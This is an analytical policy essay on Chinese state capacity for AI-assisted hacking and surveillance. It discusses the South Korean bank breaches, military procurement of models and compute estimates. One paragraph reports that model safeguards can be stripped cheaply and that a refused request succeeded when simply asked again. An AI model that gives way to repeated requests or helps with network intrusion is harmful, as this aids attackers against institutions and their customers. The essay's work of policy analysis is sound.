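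A state can make up for some of a model's weaknesses with people. mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Anthropic's Mythos would be much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that the difference would be smaller for a government that might employ hundreds of hacking experts, who can take over when the model gets stuck. The argument is plausible for single operations but weaker for very large campaigns, where even hundreds of experts could not step in thousands of times a day.

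Getting past safeguards would add little to the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. When V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again.

### South Korean banks and Chinese military orders

A state probably did not carry out the best-known attack with a DeepSeek model. Around the end of September 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches affected at least seven institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including about 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers.

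The American security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool in which AI agents test a network for weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller. For some other tasks, the attacker connected Claude Code to GLM-5.3 and to Grok 4.6, an American model.

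CrowdStrike judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who probably wanted money. The attacker had asked an AI tool to write a résumé listing the hacking results, and the résumé described a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike cautioned that this did not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that South Korean police were still considering whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

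If the attacker was one person with a free tool and rented access to a small, cheap model, a Chinese intelligence service could do at least as much, however much computing power DeepSeek has. But it would be a mistake to cite the breaches as an example of Chinese state hacking, or to attribute them to DeepSeek alone, since the attacker also used an American model.

The evidence about the Chinese military concerns what it wants to buy. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes what the two House committees found when they examined the military's purchasing notices for their November report. A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network, where the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Such exercises could train forces for offence or defence, since defenders also need a realistic attacker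 to practise against. The committees reported no case of Chinese forces using the model in a real operation.

Other notices show that the military depends little on any one laboratory. In October 2024, before V3, the military sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, and required all four to work on an internal network without internet access. Measuring only DeepSeek's compute would therefore reveal little about the models available to the Chinese military, which can pick the best one for each job and replace it when a better one appears.

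An annex to the House report goes further and alleges a link between Zhipu, the laboratory also known as Z.ai, and a spying unit, the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force. People associated with the bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau has a channel to Zhipu, but they did not report what the two sides discussed. Zhipu also announced GLM-5.3 that August, which could easily be a coincidence.

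Even if the channel exists, its purpose is unclear. The committees understood the bureau to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. This combination is normal for the Chinese military, which treats cyber operations as part of information warfare, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). The visitors might have wanted a model for hacking, for reading intercepted messages or for office work. The committees also produced a classified annex, so they may have stronger evidence than what is public.

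### Reading what the spies collect

Hacking needs few chips because a service chooses its targets. Translation, surveillance and sifting collected data can need many more because the model has to process everything that comes in. A service that collected 10 billion messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each, would have to process a trillion tokens every day, as many as 10,000 simulated attacks use in total. It could reuse little of its earlier work because each message is new.

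With V4 Pro, reading the messages would take about 3,300 H800s. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each one, it would need about 20,000 H800s, with not much less processing power than all the Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent company in 2025. The real number would be higher, because chips work less efficiently when a model is writing.

A sensible service would avoid this, for example by first using a keyword search or a very small model to discard most of the messages. If only 1% reached V4 Pro, 200 chips would be enough, but the service would miss any important message that the filter discarded. A shortage of chips would therefore be more likely to make surveillance less thorough than to stop it, and the loss of thoroughness would be hard to see from outside.

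Secrecy also makes chips more important to these services. A service that sent intercepted messages to a foreign company would reveal what it was collecting, so it has good reason to run models on its own hardware. The military's request for models on a network without internet access is consistent with this. Services do not always take this precaution. The group that Anthropic caught used Claude to sort stolen data on computers it did not control. But a few stolen databases are much easier to hide among a company's ordinary traffic than a permanent stream of intercepted messages.

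The official case for chip controls is stronger for intelligence collection and analysis, which the 2022 rule listed among its targets, than for hacking. How much intelligence a service can collect and analyze depends on its hardware. The usual way of counting chips would still give the wrong answer. An assessor interested in surveillance should give much more weight to Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's chips than one interested in the next DeepSeek model, because those chips are more useful for running models than for training them.

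There is less public evidence of AI in Chinese intelligence work than in hacking. Alex Colville, writing in an issue of the newsletter China Brief (Hope, Costello and colleagues, 2025), calls DeepSeek "a tool tuned for social governance". "Social governance" is a Chinese official term for managing the population. Private firms also do some intelligence work. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence from the Iran war that "exposed" American forces. An assessor would have to count such firms' computers as well as the government's.

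### The case that the danger is overstated

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that nobody had traced much serious harm to GLM-5.3. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he had earlier criticised people who assume that anyone who downloads a model can match its full performance without the necessary computing power and tools.

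Lambert's point about harm is a good answer to anyone who expected a disaster as soon as the model came out. CrowdStrike did find GLM-5.3 in the South Korean case, but only in a supporting role. The absence of traced harm is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, because GLM-5.3 had been out for only about two months and spies try not to be noticed. When they run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company can see their requests and report them, as Anthropic did in 2025. Hunt.io and CrowdStrike knew which models the hackers had used because both found folders that the hackers had left open to the internet, which a careful service would not have done.

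This means a lack of known cases should change an assessor's mind only a little, in either direction, but it doesn't justify assuming that a lot of hidden harm exists.

The earlier argument about computing power and tools applies better to amateurs than to states. A government can easily afford the chips for a large hacking campaign, and ARTEX and Claude Code show that much of the software is already available. People who can combine the two well may still be scarce, but China's services had plenty of experienced hackers before any of these models existed.

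Others stress that defenders benefit too. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that open-weight models make cyber defence easier, citing an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Lee reported that after the bank breaches, South Korean authorities considered relaxing rules that separate financial companies' internal networks from the internet, so that the companies could use AI to defend themselves. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested Meta's most advanced models for cyber abilities, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s has not happened.

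Saxe does not expect this to last without effort. The same discussion covers how states will further train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi to turn them into cyber weapons. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that policy should move beyond trying to keep the best models away from attackers, who can already use open-weight models to secretly search for unknown flaws. His position is more convincing than either extreme because it separates what a state could do from what anyone has caught it doing. An estimate of potential concerns what a state could do, and defenders' progress determines how much damage would follow.

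### What to look at besides chips

An assessor can still use a chip count to estimate how good a model China could build without foreign help and how much text its cyber and intelligence services could process. The assessor needs other evidence to judge anything else about those services' capabilities.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies' account records | Whether a service uses foreign models, and for what | Resellers hide the real customer |
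| Tests of downloadable Chinese models on long attacks | The least a service could do if it lost foreign access | The tests have no defenders and miss specially trained versions |
| Files from attackers' servers | Which models the attackers used, and how much they left to them | Only careless attackers leave such files |
| Number of simultaneous targets, and the time between a flaw's publication and its first use | Whether operations are getting larger or faster | Hiring more hackers could have the same effect |
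| Military purchasing notices | Which models the forces want, for which tasks and on what kind of network | They show plans, and secret purchases may never appear |
| Servers in the data centres of agencies and their contractors | How much intercepted material they could process | The buildings are hard to find, and power use does not reveal the task |
| Contacts between laboratories and military units | Possible access to unreleased models or special training | A visit does not reveal its purpose |

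For hacking, files from attackers' servers deserve the most weight because they show what people did with a model against real targets. They show only the minimum a state can do, since the most capable services are the least likely to leave such files behind. For intelligence work, the best evidence would be the number and type of servers that agencies install on their own closed networks. The purchasing notices for the command system and the isolated network are a starting point, and later notices would help more if they gave quantities.
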